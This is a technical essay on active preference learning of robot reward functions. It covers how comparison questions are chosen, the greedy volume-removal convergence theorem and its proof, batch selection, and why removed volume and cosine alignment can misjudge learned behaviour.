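# Convergence guarantees for choosing preference questions, and what remains of them outside ideal conditions

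## How a learner chooses which comparisons to ask

Active preference learning is a way to find out what a person wants by showing them pairs of options and asking which one they prefer. An algorithm picks each pair, aiming to need as few answers as possible. From the answers it learns a reward function, which gives every possible behaviour a number, with higher numbers for behaviour the person likes better. A robot can then plan for high reward, and the developers of a language model can train it to write replies that score well.

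Roboticists turned to comparisons because people find the alternatives too hard. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, points out that few people can steer the seven joints of a robot arm at once to demonstrate a motion. Drivers can show a car only how they drive, not how they would like it to drive. Rating a manoeuvre from 1 to 10 is hard too. Saying which of two manoeuvres is better is much easier, but Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh note in *APReL*, which describes a software library for this kind of learning, that a comparison carries at most one bit of information. The choice of question therefore matters a great deal.

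### Features, weights and answers

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a household robot that picks up plates from a kitchen table. Suppose that only how fast it moves and how far it stays from obstacles matter. The designers then describe each movement by two features, speed and clearance, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Movement A is fast and passes close to obstacles, with features Φ(A) = (0.9, 0.2). Movement B is slower and keeps farther from them, with Φ(B) = (0.4, 0.6).

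The unknown weight vector w represents how much the person values each feature, and the reward of a movement is w·Φ, the sum of each feature times its weight. For someone with w = (0.8, 0.6), A has a reward of 0.84 and B has a reward of 0.68. For someone with w = (0.6, 0.8), the rewards are 0.70 for A and 0.72 for B, so this person slightly prefers B.

The two options affect the answer only through their feature difference, ψ = Φ(A) − Φ(B), which is (0.5, −0.4) here. The margin w·ψ is the reward of A minus the reward of B, which is 0.16 for the first person and −0.02 for the second. A question whose margin is close to zero is a near-tie. Real tasks have more features. Sadigh's driving experiments use five: distance from the road's edges, staying in lane, speed, heading and distance from the other car.

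People are not perfectly consistent, so the learner needs a model of how they answer. The usual one is the logistic answer model, which statisticians also call the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·ψ))

The person picks A with probability 0.50 at a margin of 0, 0.73 at a margin of 1, and 0.95 at a margin of 3. So they go against their own reward function about 27% of the time at a margin of 1 and about 5% of the time at a margin of 3. Under the model, these errors are also independent from question to question.

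If people made no errors, doubling every weight in w would change no answer, so *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) restricts w to length 1 or less. Under the logistic model, however, the length of w matters, because a longer w means a more decisive person. With w no longer than 1, the margin cannot exceed the length of ψ. In the plate example that length is at most √2, so no answer could be more than about 80% certain. The units in which designers measure the features therefore affect how much noise the model assumes.

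The learner keeps a belief, a probability distribution over w. Sadigh starts with a uniform belief over all vectors of length at most 1. After each answer, Bayes' rule updates it:

p(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) · p(w)

Suppose only two weight vectors remain, equally probable, and the next question has margin +1 under the first and −1 under the second. If the person answers A, the rule multiplies the first vector's probability by 0.73 and the second's by 0.27. The results, 0.37 and 0.13, add up to 0.50, so the rule rescales them to 0.73 and 0.27.

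### What an error-free answer rules out

Now suppose the person never errs. They then answer A exactly when w·ψ > 0, and B exactly when w·ψ < 0. The boundary between the two cases is the set of vectors w with w·ψ = 0, which are those at right angles to ψ. This set is a line when there are two features, a plane when there are three, and a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a plane, when there are more.

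The boundary always passes through the origin because the inequality has no constant term. A fixed bonus added to every option's reward would cancel in the difference, so no answer can reveal one. Because the boundary passes through the origin, every positive multiple of w lies on the same side as w, so error-free answers can reveal the direction of w but not its length. One such answer leaves half the space, as Bıyık (2022) illustrates in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, and several leave the overlap of several halves, a wedge with its tip at the origin. Logistic answers reduce the probability on the rejected side without setting it to zero.

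With two features, w is a direction on a circle, which we can write as an angle θ from the speed axis. Let the person's true angle be 50°, so w is about (0.64, 0.77). The learner starts with the full 360° and can ask any question. Its first question can cut the circle anywhere, and each later question cuts the remaining arc in half.

| Feature difference ψ (speed, clearance) | Margin w·ψ | Answer | Remaining arc | Width |
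|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.64 | A | −90° to 90° | 180° |
| (0, 1) | 0.77 | A | 0° to 90° | 90° |
| (−0.71, 0.71) | 0.09 | A | 45° to 90° | 45° |
| (−0.92, 0.38) | −0.30 | B | 45° to 67.5° | 22.5° |
| (−0.83, 0.56) | −0.11 | B | 45° to 56.25° | 11.25° |

After n answers, the arc is 360°/2ⁿ wide. Eight answers are enough to place w within 1° if the learner guesses the middle of the remaining arc.

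Random questions narrow the arc much more slowly than halving questions. Once the arc is 11.25° wide, a line through the origin in a random direction has only a 1 in 16 chance of crossing it, and the answer to a question that misses the arc is already known. Ten random questions leave an arc of about 33° on average, whereas ten halving questions leave 0.35°. Choosing questions actively is therefore attractive, at least while answers are free of error. But as the arc shrinks, the halving questions become near-ties. With ψ of length 1, the tenth question has a margin of at most 0.006, and under the logistic model its answer would be almost as likely to be wrong as right.

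### Two ways to score a question

The good questions are obvious on the circle, but with many features and noisy answers, the learner needs a score it can compute for any candidate question. Both scores below use p̄, the average of P(A | w) over the current belief, which is the learner's predicted probability that the person will say A.

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, score a question by volume removal. "Volume" here means the total mass of the belief before rescaling. The answer A leaves a mass of p̄ and removes 1 − p̄, while B leaves 1 − p̄ and removes p̄. Sadigh and colleagues maximise the smaller of the two removals:

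min(p̄, 1 − p̄)

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues instead write the score as an expectation over the answer, which for two options is 2p̄(1 − p̄). The two formulas give different numbers but rank questions the same way, since both rise as p̄ approaches one half. Both give 0.5 when the learner considers the two answers equally likely, but when p̄ = 0.9 the first gives 0.1 and the second gives 0.18. So volume removal favours the questions whose answers the learner can least predict.

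Information gain is the expected fall in the entropy of the belief, where entropy, written H, measures in bits how spread out a distribution is. For a pairwise question there are two equivalent ways of writing it:

H(w) − E[H(w | answer)] = h(p̄) − E[h(P(A | w))]

Here h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p, and the last expectation is over the belief. Bıyık and colleagues interpret the right-hand side as a trade-off. The term h(p̄) is the learner's uncertainty about the person's answer. The subtracted term is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew w, which comes only from the person's indecision.

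If answers are free of error, the subtracted term is zero. A halving question on the circle is then worth exactly one bit, and the two scores agree on which question is best. When answers are noisy, the scores can disagree. In the earlier example of two equally probable weight vectors with margins of +1 and −1, the question is worth 1 − 0.84 = 0.16 bits. With margins of +3 and −3, it would be worth 0.72 bits, because the person would answer more reliably. Volume removal gives both questions the same score of 0.5 because it doesn't account for this difference in noise, so using it can lead to useless questions.

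### One question at a time

Most of these methods choose questions greedily. The learner scores the candidate questions against its current belief, asks the one with the highest score, updates the belief and repeats. It does not check whether a slightly worse question now would allow a much better one later.

Ideally, a learner would follow the best adaptive strategy, a complete plan, fixed in advance, that gives the first question, a second question for each possible answer to the first, and so on. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) describes such an adaptive sequence as the ideal for a robot, but uses a greedy method instead.

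Planning ahead doesn't help on the circle. Any n answers with two outcomes each divide the circle into at most 2ⁿ pieces, and repeated halving already produces that many equal pieces. Planning can help when physical constraints or a fixed list limit which questions the learner can ask, because an early question that looks best by itself may combine badly with the remaining ones.

Finding the best strategy by search is infeasible even for modest problems. Suppose the learner has a pool of 200 questions and may ask ten. A strategy must name a question at each of the 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 points in the tree, so there are 200¹⁰²³ strategies, a number with more than 2,300 digits. Greedy selection needs about 2,000 evaluations, because it scores about 200 questions at each of ten steps.

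A learner can plan more efficiently than by listing every strategy if it works backwards from the last question and treats two histories as the same when they contain the same answers in a different order. But there are still about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ ways to pick ten questions from 200. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) gives this figure for the simpler task of fixing ten questions in advance. Each set of ten has 2¹⁰ possible patterns of answers, so the learner would have to evaluate more than 10¹⁹ final beliefs.

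Large counts do not rule out a shortcut, but Biyik and colleagues and the *APReL* description both make the stronger claim that choosing questions optimally is NP-hard, citing Ailon's 2012 paper on ranking from pairwise preferences. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The convergence theorem for volume removal matters because it compares the greedy method with a best strategy that nobody knows how to compute efficiently.

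### What "convergence" can mean

Researchers who report that a learner converges may be referring to any of several quantities. In the circle example, the arc is 11.25° wide after five halving answers, so an estimate in its middle is at most 5.6° from the true w.

| What improves | How to measure it | On the circle after five answers |
|---|---|---|
| Volume removed | Share of the initial belief that the answers have eliminated | 97% |
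| Entropy | Fall in bits since the start | 5 bits |
| Error in w | Angle between the estimate and the true w, or the cosine of that angle | Cosine of at least 0.995 |
| Prediction | Share of new comparisons on which the estimate gives the person's answer | About 97% or more, for ψ in random directions |
| Behaviour | Reward lost by acting on the estimate (regret) | At most 0.5%, if the robot can choose any movement on a quarter-circle of speed and clearance |

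The numbers are similar here because the example is simple. In general they need not change together, and even measures with the same name can differ. Robotics papers mostly report "alignment", the cosine between the learned and true weights, which simulations can compute because the experimenter picks the true w. Sadigh averages the cosine over the whole belief, so it starts at 0 for a uniform belief and approaches 1. Bıyık and Sadigh average the weight vectors first and then take one cosine. For a belief spread evenly over a half-circle centered on the true direction, Sadigh's measure gives 0.64, while Bıyık and Sadigh's gives the maximum of 1, although every direction in the half-circle is still equally likely.

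With real people there is no true w to compare against, so Biyik, Anari and Sadigh also measure prediction, using the log-likelihood that the learned model assigns to comparisons kept out of training. This rewards well-judged probabilities as well as correct guesses. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues tested behaviour more directly in a user study. They computed the best trajectory under each of two learned reward functions and asked participants which one suited them better.

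Volume removal and information gain both reduce uncertainty about the reward parameters, as *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) observes, but the person usually cares about the robot's behaviour. *APReL* treats finding the best behaviour as a separate problem with its own selection rules. The two goals can differ greatly. If the kitchen leaves the robot only two possible routes to the plates, one error-free comparison between them settles which it should take, even though half of the circle of reward parameters remains possible.

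## The theorem under ideal assumptions, and its proof

A greedy learner, which always asks the question with the highest volume-removal score, could in principle do much worse than one that plans ahead. Sadigh and colleagues limited that risk by proving a bound on the number of questions their method needs to converge. Bıyık and Sadigh restate the bound as a comparison with the best adaptive strategy. The greedy learner removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as that strategy if it can ask ln(1/ε) times as many questions.

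If the best strategy removes a volume V* with k questions, greedy selection removes at least (1 − ε)V* with k·ln(1/ε) questions, where ε is the fraction of V* we are willing to give up. For ε = 0.05, ln(1/ε) is about 3, so greedy selection removes at least 95% as much volume with about three times as many questions. The factor ln(1/ε) doesn't depend on the number of features or the size of the question pool.

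Bıyık and Sadigh's own result, Theorem 3.1 of their 2018 paper, extends the bound to learners that choose b questions at once and update the belief only after all b answers. Such a learner needs b·ln(1/ε) times as many questions as the best strategy. The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The learner searches only a random sample of the possible questions, but this causes no error.
2. The person answers according to the logistic model, and the learner updates its belief with the same model. The learner in fact uses an approximation to the model for speed, but this causes no error either.
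3. The learner represents its belief by a finite number of samples of w, and it searches for the best question on a surface with many local peaks. Neither causes any error.

In other words, the learner has unlimited computing power and the person behaves exactly as the model predicts.

### A pool of four questions

A small example shows that greedy selection can be suboptimal. Suppose the household robot's user values both speed and clearance, so the direction of w lies between 0° and 90°, and the learner considers every direction in that range equally likely. The user always answers correctly. The learner may ask two of four questions, whose boundaries are at 9°, 36°, 45° and 63°. Each answer reveals whether the direction of w is above or below that question's boundary.

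After two answers, the learner knows which arc the direction lies in. If that arc held a share s of the initial belief, the answers have removed 1 − s. The chance of ending up in that arc is also s, so the expected volume left is the sum of s² over all possible arcs.

| Plan | First question | Second question | Shares of the possible final arcs | Expected volume removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed pair | 36° | 63° | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 66% |
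| Greedy selection | 45° | 9° if below, 63° if above | 0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 | 70% |
| Best adaptive strategy | 36° | 9° if below, 63° if above | 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 72% |

Greedy selection starts with the 45° question because it removes 50% of the volume, while the 36° question removes only 48%. But the 36° question combines better with the other two because it lies halfway between them. The best strategy therefore starts with the 36° question, removing 2 percentage points less than greedy selection on the first question and 4 more on the second. Greedy selection still removes 97% as much volume as the best strategy, and it removes more than the best fixed pair because it can choose its second question after seeing the first answer.

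### Diminishing returns

The proof depends on the fact that a question never removes more volume later than it would have removed earlier. To see why, let m_A be the mass that would remain if the person answered A, and m_B the mass that would remain if they answered B. Both are shares of the initial belief, and the learner does not rescale them after each answer. The current mass is m_A + m_B. The person answers A with probability m_A/(m_A + m_B), which removes m_B, and answers B with probability m_B/(m_A + m_B), which removes m_A. The expected removal is therefore

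Δ = 2·m_A·m_B / (m_A + m_B)

This is the harmonic mean of m_A and m_B, so it falls if either of them falls and the other doesn't rise. Further answers can only remove mass, so neither m_A nor m_B can grow, and therefore Δ can't grow either.

For the 63° question, m_A and m_B start at 0.7 and 0.3, so Δ is 0.42. If an earlier answer shows that the direction is above 45°, m_A and m_B become 0.2 and 0.3, and Δ falls to 0.24. If it shows that the direction is below 45°, the answer to the 63° question is already known, so asking it removes nothing.

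The argument works only because the learner measures volume against the initial belief. If it measured volume as a share of the current belief, the value of the 63° question would rise from 0.42 to 0.48 after the answer "above 45°", because the boundary would then lie closer to the middle of the remaining range. The rescaling does not change which question scores highest at any one step, so the learner can ignore it when choosing a question.

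The same inequality holds when answers are noisy. Under the logistic model, each answer multiplies the mass at each w by a probability below 1, so m_A and m_B still shrink. The proof also covers Sadigh and colleagues' version of the score, because that version ranks questions the same way.

A function of sets is submodular if adding an item to a set never gains more than adding it to a subset of that set. When the items are questions, the gain is an average over all the answers the person might give. Adaptive submodularity is stricter because it requires that a question's expected gain never rise as the person answers other questions, whatever those answers are. It implies ordinary submodularity, because an inequality that holds for every set of answers also holds on average.

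The reverse is false, and information gain is a counterexample. With error-free answers, the 63° question yields an expected h(0.3) = 0.88 bits at the start. After the 45° question, it yields nothing if the answer was "below" and h(0.4) = 0.97 bits if the answer was "above", an average of 0.49 bits. The gain therefore diminishes on average but increases after "above", so information gain is submodular here but not adaptive submodular.

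The theorem needs the stricter condition because its benchmark is the best adaptive strategy, which chooses the second question based on the first answer. The proof must therefore bound the value of the second question given that specific answer, not just on average over all answers. Ordinary submodularity supports a comparison only with the best list of questions fixed in advance, which in the example removes 66% of the volume, compared with 72% for the best adaptive strategy. Bıyık and Sadigh's proof refers to the literature on submodular functions in general, while Bıyık's 2022 thesis refers, more accurately, to adaptive submodular functions.

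### The greedy bound, step by step

Let V(l) be the expected volume that greedy selection removes with l questions, and V* the expected volume that the best adaptive strategy removes with k questions.

Suppose the learner asks l greedy questions and then runs the entire best strategy from the start, ignoring the answers it already has. The combined run removes at least V*, because the best strategy alone removes that much and the earlier answers cannot put any mass back.

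Now consider how much the k additional questions can contribute. By adaptive submodularity, each of them removes on average no more than it would have removed if the learner had asked it immediately after the l greedy questions. At that point no question removes more than the greedy choice, which by definition has the highest expected removal. So the k additional questions together remove at most k times what the next greedy question removes:

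V* ≤ V(l) + k·[V(l+1) − V(l)]

Rearranging this gives a statement about the gap between greedy selection and the best strategy:

V* − V(l+1) ≤ (1 − 1/k)·[V* − V(l)]

Each greedy question therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. The gap starts at V*, since greedy selection has removed nothing before its first question. After l questions it is at most (1 − 1/k)^l·V*. Because 1 − x is never greater than exp(−x), this is at most exp(−l/k)·V*, and so

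V(l) ≥ [1 − exp(−l/k)]·V*

Setting l = k·ln(1/ε) makes exp(−l/k) equal to ε, which gives the theorem for questions asked one at a time. If greedy selection asks only as many questions as the best strategy, then l = k and the bound is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

In the four-question example, k is 2 and V* is 0.72. The first greedy question must close at least half of the 0.72 gap, or 0.36, and it removes 0.50. The second must close at least half of the remaining 0.22, and it removes 0.20. The bound for two questions is (1 − 1/e) × 0.72, or about 0.46, and greedy selection removes 0.70. The theorem would require six questions to guarantee 95% of V*, more than the pool contains, but greedy selection passes that mark with two.

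The gap between 0.46 and 0.70 arises because the proof allows for the worst case, in which each of the best strategy's k questions could remove as much as the greedy choice, even after the others have been asked. In practice the k questions overlap, and most of them remove less than the best one.

V(l) and V* are both averages over the answers that the initial belief predicts, so the bound does not hold separately for every person. For a user in the example whose true direction is 20°, the best strategy leaves the arc from 9° to 36° and removes 70% of the volume. Greedy selection leaves the arc from 9° to 45° and removes 60%. That is 86% of what the best strategy removes for this user, compared with 97% on average.

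### What batches cost

Asking questions one at a time is slow, because after every answer the learner has to draw new samples from its belief and search for a new question. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore choose ten questions at once. They start with 500,000 candidates, keep the 200 with the highest scores, and reduce these to ten. They propose four ways to do this:

- *Top-ten selection* takes the ten highest-scoring questions. The paper calls this "greedy selection", but it is different from asking one question at a time.
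- *Successive elimination* finds the two questions with the most similar feature differences, discards the one with the lower score, and repeats until ten are left.
- *Medoid selection* sorts the questions into ten clusters of similar ones and takes the most central question of each cluster.
- *Boundary medoid selection* does the same, but only with the questions on the outer edge of the set.

Theorem 3.1 covers top-ten selection and successive elimination because both always keep the best question. The best question is in the top ten by definition, and in successive elimination it never scores lower than the question it is paired with. The clustering methods may drop it if it is not at the centre of its cluster.

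This argument works only if the score that ranks the batch has the same maximum as volume removal. The 2018 paper uses an entropy that it writes as conditional on w. The proof works if this means h(p̄), which has the same maximum, but not if it means the entropy that remains once w is known.

The rest of the proof is short. Every batch contains the question that greedy selection would have asked, and Bıyık and Sadigh assume that the other b − 1 questions remove no volume at all. Those questions cannot put mass back, so each batch still closes at least 1/k of the gap. The learner therefore needs k·ln(1/ε) batches, which means b times as many questions. If the best strategy needs 20 questions, the numbers are as follows:

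| Share of the best strategy's volume | ln(1/ε) | Questions asked one at a time | Questions in batches of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 1.0 | 20 | 200 |
| 90% | 2.3 | 47 | 470 |
| 95% | 3.0 | 60 | 600 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 93 | 930 |

At 95%, the factor is about 3 for single questions and about 30 for batches.

The factor of ten is more pessimistic for some methods than for others. It can be close to accurate for top-ten selection, because the ten highest-scoring questions may be near-copies of one another, and if the person makes no errors, a second answer to the same question removes nothing. Successive elimination avoids near-copies, so the answers to its other nine questions usually remove a good deal.

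The theorem's guarantee is a poor guide to which batch method to use. It is the same for successive elimination and top-ten selection, but Bıyık found differences when he compared the batch methods on four simulated tasks, with 100 error-free simulated users in each. Successive elimination learned the weights significantly better than top-ten selection in three tasks, and its advantage in the fourth fell just short of significance. Boundary medoid selection, which has no guarantee, beat top-ten selection in all four.

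Batches save computing time. On the driving task, Bıyık measured an average of 79.2 seconds to generate one question when the learner optimised each question separately, and 5.5 seconds per question with successive elimination. At these speeds, 60 single questions would take about 79 minutes to compute and 600 batched questions about 55 minutes. So even if the pessimistic count were right, batches would need less computing time, but the person would have to answer ten times as many questions.

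### Where the proof uses each assumption

The claim that no question removes more than the greedy choice needs both the first and third assumptions. The best strategy in the theorem can use any question the robot could physically show, while the batch learner can use only the questions it sampled. Without the first assumption, the best strategy might therefore have a question that removes more than any in the learner's pool. The inequality would then contain the amount that question removes, and the step from there to V(l+1) − V(l) would fail.

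The third assumption has two parts. The learner must know each question's true score, though in practice it estimates the score from samples of w (1,000 of them in Bıyık and Sadigh's experiments). It must also find the question with the highest score. A batch learner does this easily by scoring every question on its list. This is harder for the original method of Sadigh and colleagues, which optimises the robot's movements directly. In Bıyık's version of the driving task, a question consists of two trajectories, each with five time steps and two controls per step, so there are 20 numbers to optimise. His simulated swimming robot has 48. The search method moves from a starting point to a nearby peak in the score, which may not be the highest one.

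There is some evidence that this matters. In Bıyık's simulations, the learner that optimised one question at a time performed poorly on two tasks, landing a spacecraft and tossing an object, although the theorem gives it the stronger guarantee. He suggested that either the search or the volume-removal score could be responsible. Bıyık and colleagues later ran both tasks with information gain as the score, and the one-at-a-time learner again did poorly. They blame the continuous search, and the second result supports them because the problem persisted after the score changed.

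The second assumption, about how people answer, is needed because the proof equates the removal that the learner's model predicts for the next question with the average removal the question actually produces, V(l+1) − V(l). The two are equal only if people give each answer as often as the model predicts. The model must therefore be correct, but it need not be logistic. Diminishing returns would hold for any model of the answers, including one with errors that depend on each other, because a longer list of answers can never be more probable than a shorter list inside it.

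The second assumption also covers the approximation the learner uses to draw samples faster. This approximation replaces the logistic probability of A with min(1, exp(w·ψ)), where w·ψ is the margin, and that of B with min(1, exp(−w·ψ)). For any single w, the ratio between the two values is correct, but both are too large by a factor of 1 + exp(−|w·ψ|). This factor is 2 for a tie and close to 1 for a clear choice, so the update is biased towards weight vectors under which the question is a near-tie.

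For example, suppose that two weight vectors are equally probable, that the question has a margin of 0 under the first and 3 under the second, and that the person answers A. The logistic model raises the probability of the second vector to 0.66, because answer A had a probability of 0.95 under that vector and only 0.50 under the first. The approximation gives both vectors the value 1, so the answer leaves their probabilities at 0.50.

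Sadigh and colleagues also make the belief log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density curves downwards everywhere, so the belief cannot have two separate peaks. This makes sampling easier, but the greedy bound does not depend on it, because the derivation above works for a belief of any shape.

### Later versions

Bıyık's thesis revises the batch theorem, keeping the same factor, and adds a third method. This method uses a determinantal point process, a probability distribution over sets that favours those whose members differ from one another. His algorithm builds the batch one question at a time and always adds the highest-scoring question first, so the same proof applies.

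The thesis lists only two assumptions, that neither the approximation to the logistic model nor the sampling of w causes error. It drops the earlier assumption that sampling the questions causes no error. This is justified if the best strategy must choose from the same K questions as the learner, because the learner's highest-scoring question is then the best one available to either. The assumption is still necessary if the learner is compared with a strategy that can use any physically possible question. The thesis also omits the condition that people answer according to the model, but the proof still depends on it.

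The convergence theorem does not appear in the main text or four appendices of the 2024 journal version by Biyik and colleagues. They select questions by information gain instead of volume removal, citing failures of volume removal found since 2018. The paper's only theorem is about choosing a diverse batch with a determinantal point process. It guarantees that one algorithm finds a batch of k questions whose probability under that process is at least 1/eᵏ of the highest possible, which is about 1 in 22,000 for ten questions. The theorem does not bound the number of questions the learner needs.

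The earlier proof would not have worked for the new score. It relies on the best strategy gaining at most k times as much from k questions as the greedy strategy gains from its next one. That limit can fail because an answer can increase the information gain of a later question, as with the 63° question. Bıyık notes in his thesis that greedy selection by information gain is not necessarily within any constant factor of the best strategy, although it learned better than volume removal in his experiments.

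## What removed volume says about the learned reward

If every ideal assumption holds and the person never errs, the theorem guarantees that greedy selection removes nearly as much volume as the best adaptive strategy. But the owner of a household robot wants it to move the way they like. Removing a large volume leads to that only if three conditions hold, none of which is certain: the remaining volume is small, a small remaining volume means an accurate w, and an accurate w means good behaviour.

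### Volume removed and volume left

Suppose the best strategy halves the belief's volume with each of 20 questions, leaving 2⁻²⁰ of the initial volume, or about one millionth. With ε = 0.05, the theorem guarantees that greedy selection removes at least 95% as much volume with 60 questions. It may therefore leave about 5% of the initial volume, which is about 52,000 times as much as the best strategy leaves. On the circle of the two-feature example, the remaining arcs would be 18° for greedy selection and 0.0003° for the best strategy.

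The guarantee is this weak because the first five halving questions remove 97% of the volume. A learner that asked those five and then learned nothing from the other 55 would still satisfy the theorem.

Rewriting the bound in terms of the volume left shows what a stronger promise would cost:

volume left by greedy selection ≤ (1 − V*) + ε·V*

The first term is what the best strategy leaves. For greedy selection to leave at most about twice as much, the second term must be equally small, which means ε is about 2⁻²⁰. Then ln(1/ε) is 13.9, and greedy selection needs about 277 questions. In general, if the best strategy halves the belief k times, greedy selection needs k²·ln 2 questions, so doubling k quadruples the number of questions.

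| Greedy questions | Most volume left, by the theorem | Compared with the best strategy's 20 questions | Volume left if every question halves the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 37% | 386,000 times as much | 2⁻²⁰ |
| 60 | 5% | 52,000 times as much | 2⁻⁶⁰ |
| 100 | 0.7% | 7,100 times as much | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| 277 | 0.0002% | twice as much | 2⁻²⁷⁷ |

The last column comes from a much simpler argument. If a halving question is always available, greedy selection chooses one, because no question has a higher score. Each answer then leaves exactly half of the volume, so greedy selection matches the best strategy after 20 questions and leaves 2⁻⁶⁰ of the volume after 60.

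The questions don't have to halve the belief exactly. Lobel, Paes Leme and Vladu (2016), in *Multidimensional Binary Search for Contextual Decision-Making*, use Grünbaum's classical result that any cut through the centre of mass of a convex region leaves at most 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of its volume. Sixty such cuts leave at most about one part in a trillion. But this argument requires a suitable question at every step, and a finite pool may not contain one. The theorem about greedy selection is weaker because it also covers pools in which that method does badly.

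### The cost of reaching a target

A designer who wants the learner to reach a given accuracy needs a bound on how many questions that takes. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010), which introduced the concept, treats this as a separate problem with its own theorems. In one application, a learner has a finite list of N hypotheses, such as N candidate weight vectors, and asks questions until only the true one is left.

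They prove that, in the worst case, greedy selection needs at most ln(Q/(δη)) + 1 times as many questions as the best strategy. Here Q is the volume to remove, η is the smallest amount by which a learner can fall short of Q, and δ is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. The proof uses the greedy bound, which shows that the average shortfall decreases exponentially. If the learner still had two candidates left for even one possible person, that case alone would add at least δη to the average. So once the average is below δη, the learner has finished for every possible person.

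With N = 2²⁰ equally likely candidates, η and δ are both 1/N, and the factor is about 2·ln N + 1, or 28.7. If the best strategy always needs 20 questions, greedy selection needs at most about 575.

The average number of questions was harder to bound. Golovin and Krause first claimed a factor of ln(Q/η) + 1, but Nan and Saligrama found an error in the proof in 2017, and the corrected version has the square of that factor. *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan, 2022) later proved a factor of 4·(1 + ln(Q/η)) by a different method. In the example this is about 59, which allows 1,190 questions. The worst-case theorem gives a better bound here, because an average can't exceed the worst case and the best strategy needs 20 questions for everyone. The average-case bound is more useful when the best strategy finishes early for most people.

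The originally claimed factor does hold when the outcomes of different items are independent, as *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2024) notes in its review of earlier results. Answers to preference questions aren't independent, because they all depend on the same w.

All of these factors grow with the number of candidates the learner must tell apart. The factor ln(1/ε) in the convergence theorem is independent of the size of the problem only if ε is fixed, for example at 5%. A designer who wants to learn w to a given accuracy has to make ε smaller as the number of features grows, which makes ln(1/ε) larger.

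### Small regions that are long and thin

With two features, a small remaining volume guarantees a small error in w, because the length of the remaining arc measures both. With three features, a small remaining volume no longer guarantees a small error.

Suppose the household robot's user may also care about how quiet a movement is. The direction of w is now a point on a sphere, with a strong liking for quiet at one pole and a strong liking for noise at the other. Suppose also that the learner only compares equally quiet movements, so every feature difference has the form (a, b, 0). The boundary of each question is then a circle through both poles, and the learner can always find a question whose boundary halves the remaining region.

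After 20 answers, the region is a slice of the sphere 0.0003° across at its widest point, but it still runs the full 180° from pole to pole. The learner has removed as much volume as any strategy could with 20 error-free answers. Those answers determine the balance between speed and clearance almost exactly, but they don't show whether the person likes quiet, likes noise or doesn't care.

The direction at the middle of the slice puts no weight on quietness. The true direction is 33° away from it on average, and more questions of the same kind would not reduce that error. In a round region of the same volume, every direction would be within about 0.11° of the centre.

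Greedy selection could choose these questions, because each removes half of the volume and no question can be expected to remove more. Using information gain instead wouldn't help, since each error-free halving answer provides one bit whatever the shape of the region. A learner that chose at random among all halving questions would usually avoid the problem, because most lines through the middle of a thin region cut across it and shorten it. The risk is greatest when the options the robot can show hardly differ in quietness, because every boundary then passes close to both poles.

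Lobel and colleagues found the same weakness in a related problem, which they illustrate with drug doses. A doctor describes each patient by a vector of features u and tries to guess the right dose, which is θ·u for some unknown vector θ. The doctor then learns only whether the guess was too high or too low. The uncertainty about the next patient's dose is the width of the remaining region along that patient's u, which is the largest difference in dose between any two vectors still possible.

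Cutting through the centre of mass removes at least 37% of the volume every time, but Lobel and colleagues prove that the number of guesses that miss by more than ε can still grow in proportion to d²·log(1/(ε√d)), where d is the number of features. Their algorithm limits this number to the order of d·log(d/ε). Once the region is thin in some direction, the algorithm drops that direction and measures only the volume of the region's projection onto the others.

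*Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (2021) describes another remedy, which is to add a margin of radius r around the region and halve the volume of the thickened region. A rectangle 1 long and 0.001 wide loses half its area whether it is cut in half lengthwise or across. With r = 0.05, the lengthwise cut reduces the thickened area by only 0.5%, while the cut across, which is the useful one, reduces it by 46%.

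Neither algorithm applies directly to preference questions. In the dosing problem, the learner is given the direction of each cut and chooses only its position, whereas a preference learner chooses the direction and the cut always passes through the origin. A preference learner could still use width or thickened volume in its score, but the convergence theorem would not cover that score without a new proof.

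### What the alignment metric misses

Most robotics experiments report not volume but alignment, the cosine between the true weights and the estimate ŵ:

m = (w_true · ŵ) / (‖w_true‖ ‖ŵ‖)

Bıyık and Sadigh treat an average alignment near 1 as a sign of convergence. The thin slice would fail this test, because its average alignment is only 0.79. But alignment measures the error in w, and the robot can behave well when that error is large or badly when it is small.

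The two plate-clearing movements from the first example show both cases. For the person with w = (0.8, 0.6), A has a reward of 0.84 and B has 0.68.

| Estimate of w | Alignment | Movement the robot chooses | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | B | 19% |
| (1, 0) | 0.80 | A | None |

The better-aligned estimate produces the worse behaviour. Alignment also depends on the units of the features. If the designers multiply every clearance value by ten, they must divide the clearance weight by ten to keep the rewards the same. The alignment of the first estimate then rises from 0.96 to 0.998, although the robot would still choose B.

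Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, criticise the alignment metric on two grounds. First, very different weight vectors can have the same optimal path, while a small error in the weights can lead to a poor path. They drew 3,000 random weight vectors for a driving task and found that the weight errors were spread evenly but the path errors clustered around a few values. Second, alignment is the same in every situation, so it is little help in predicting how the robot will do in a new one unless the estimate is perfect.

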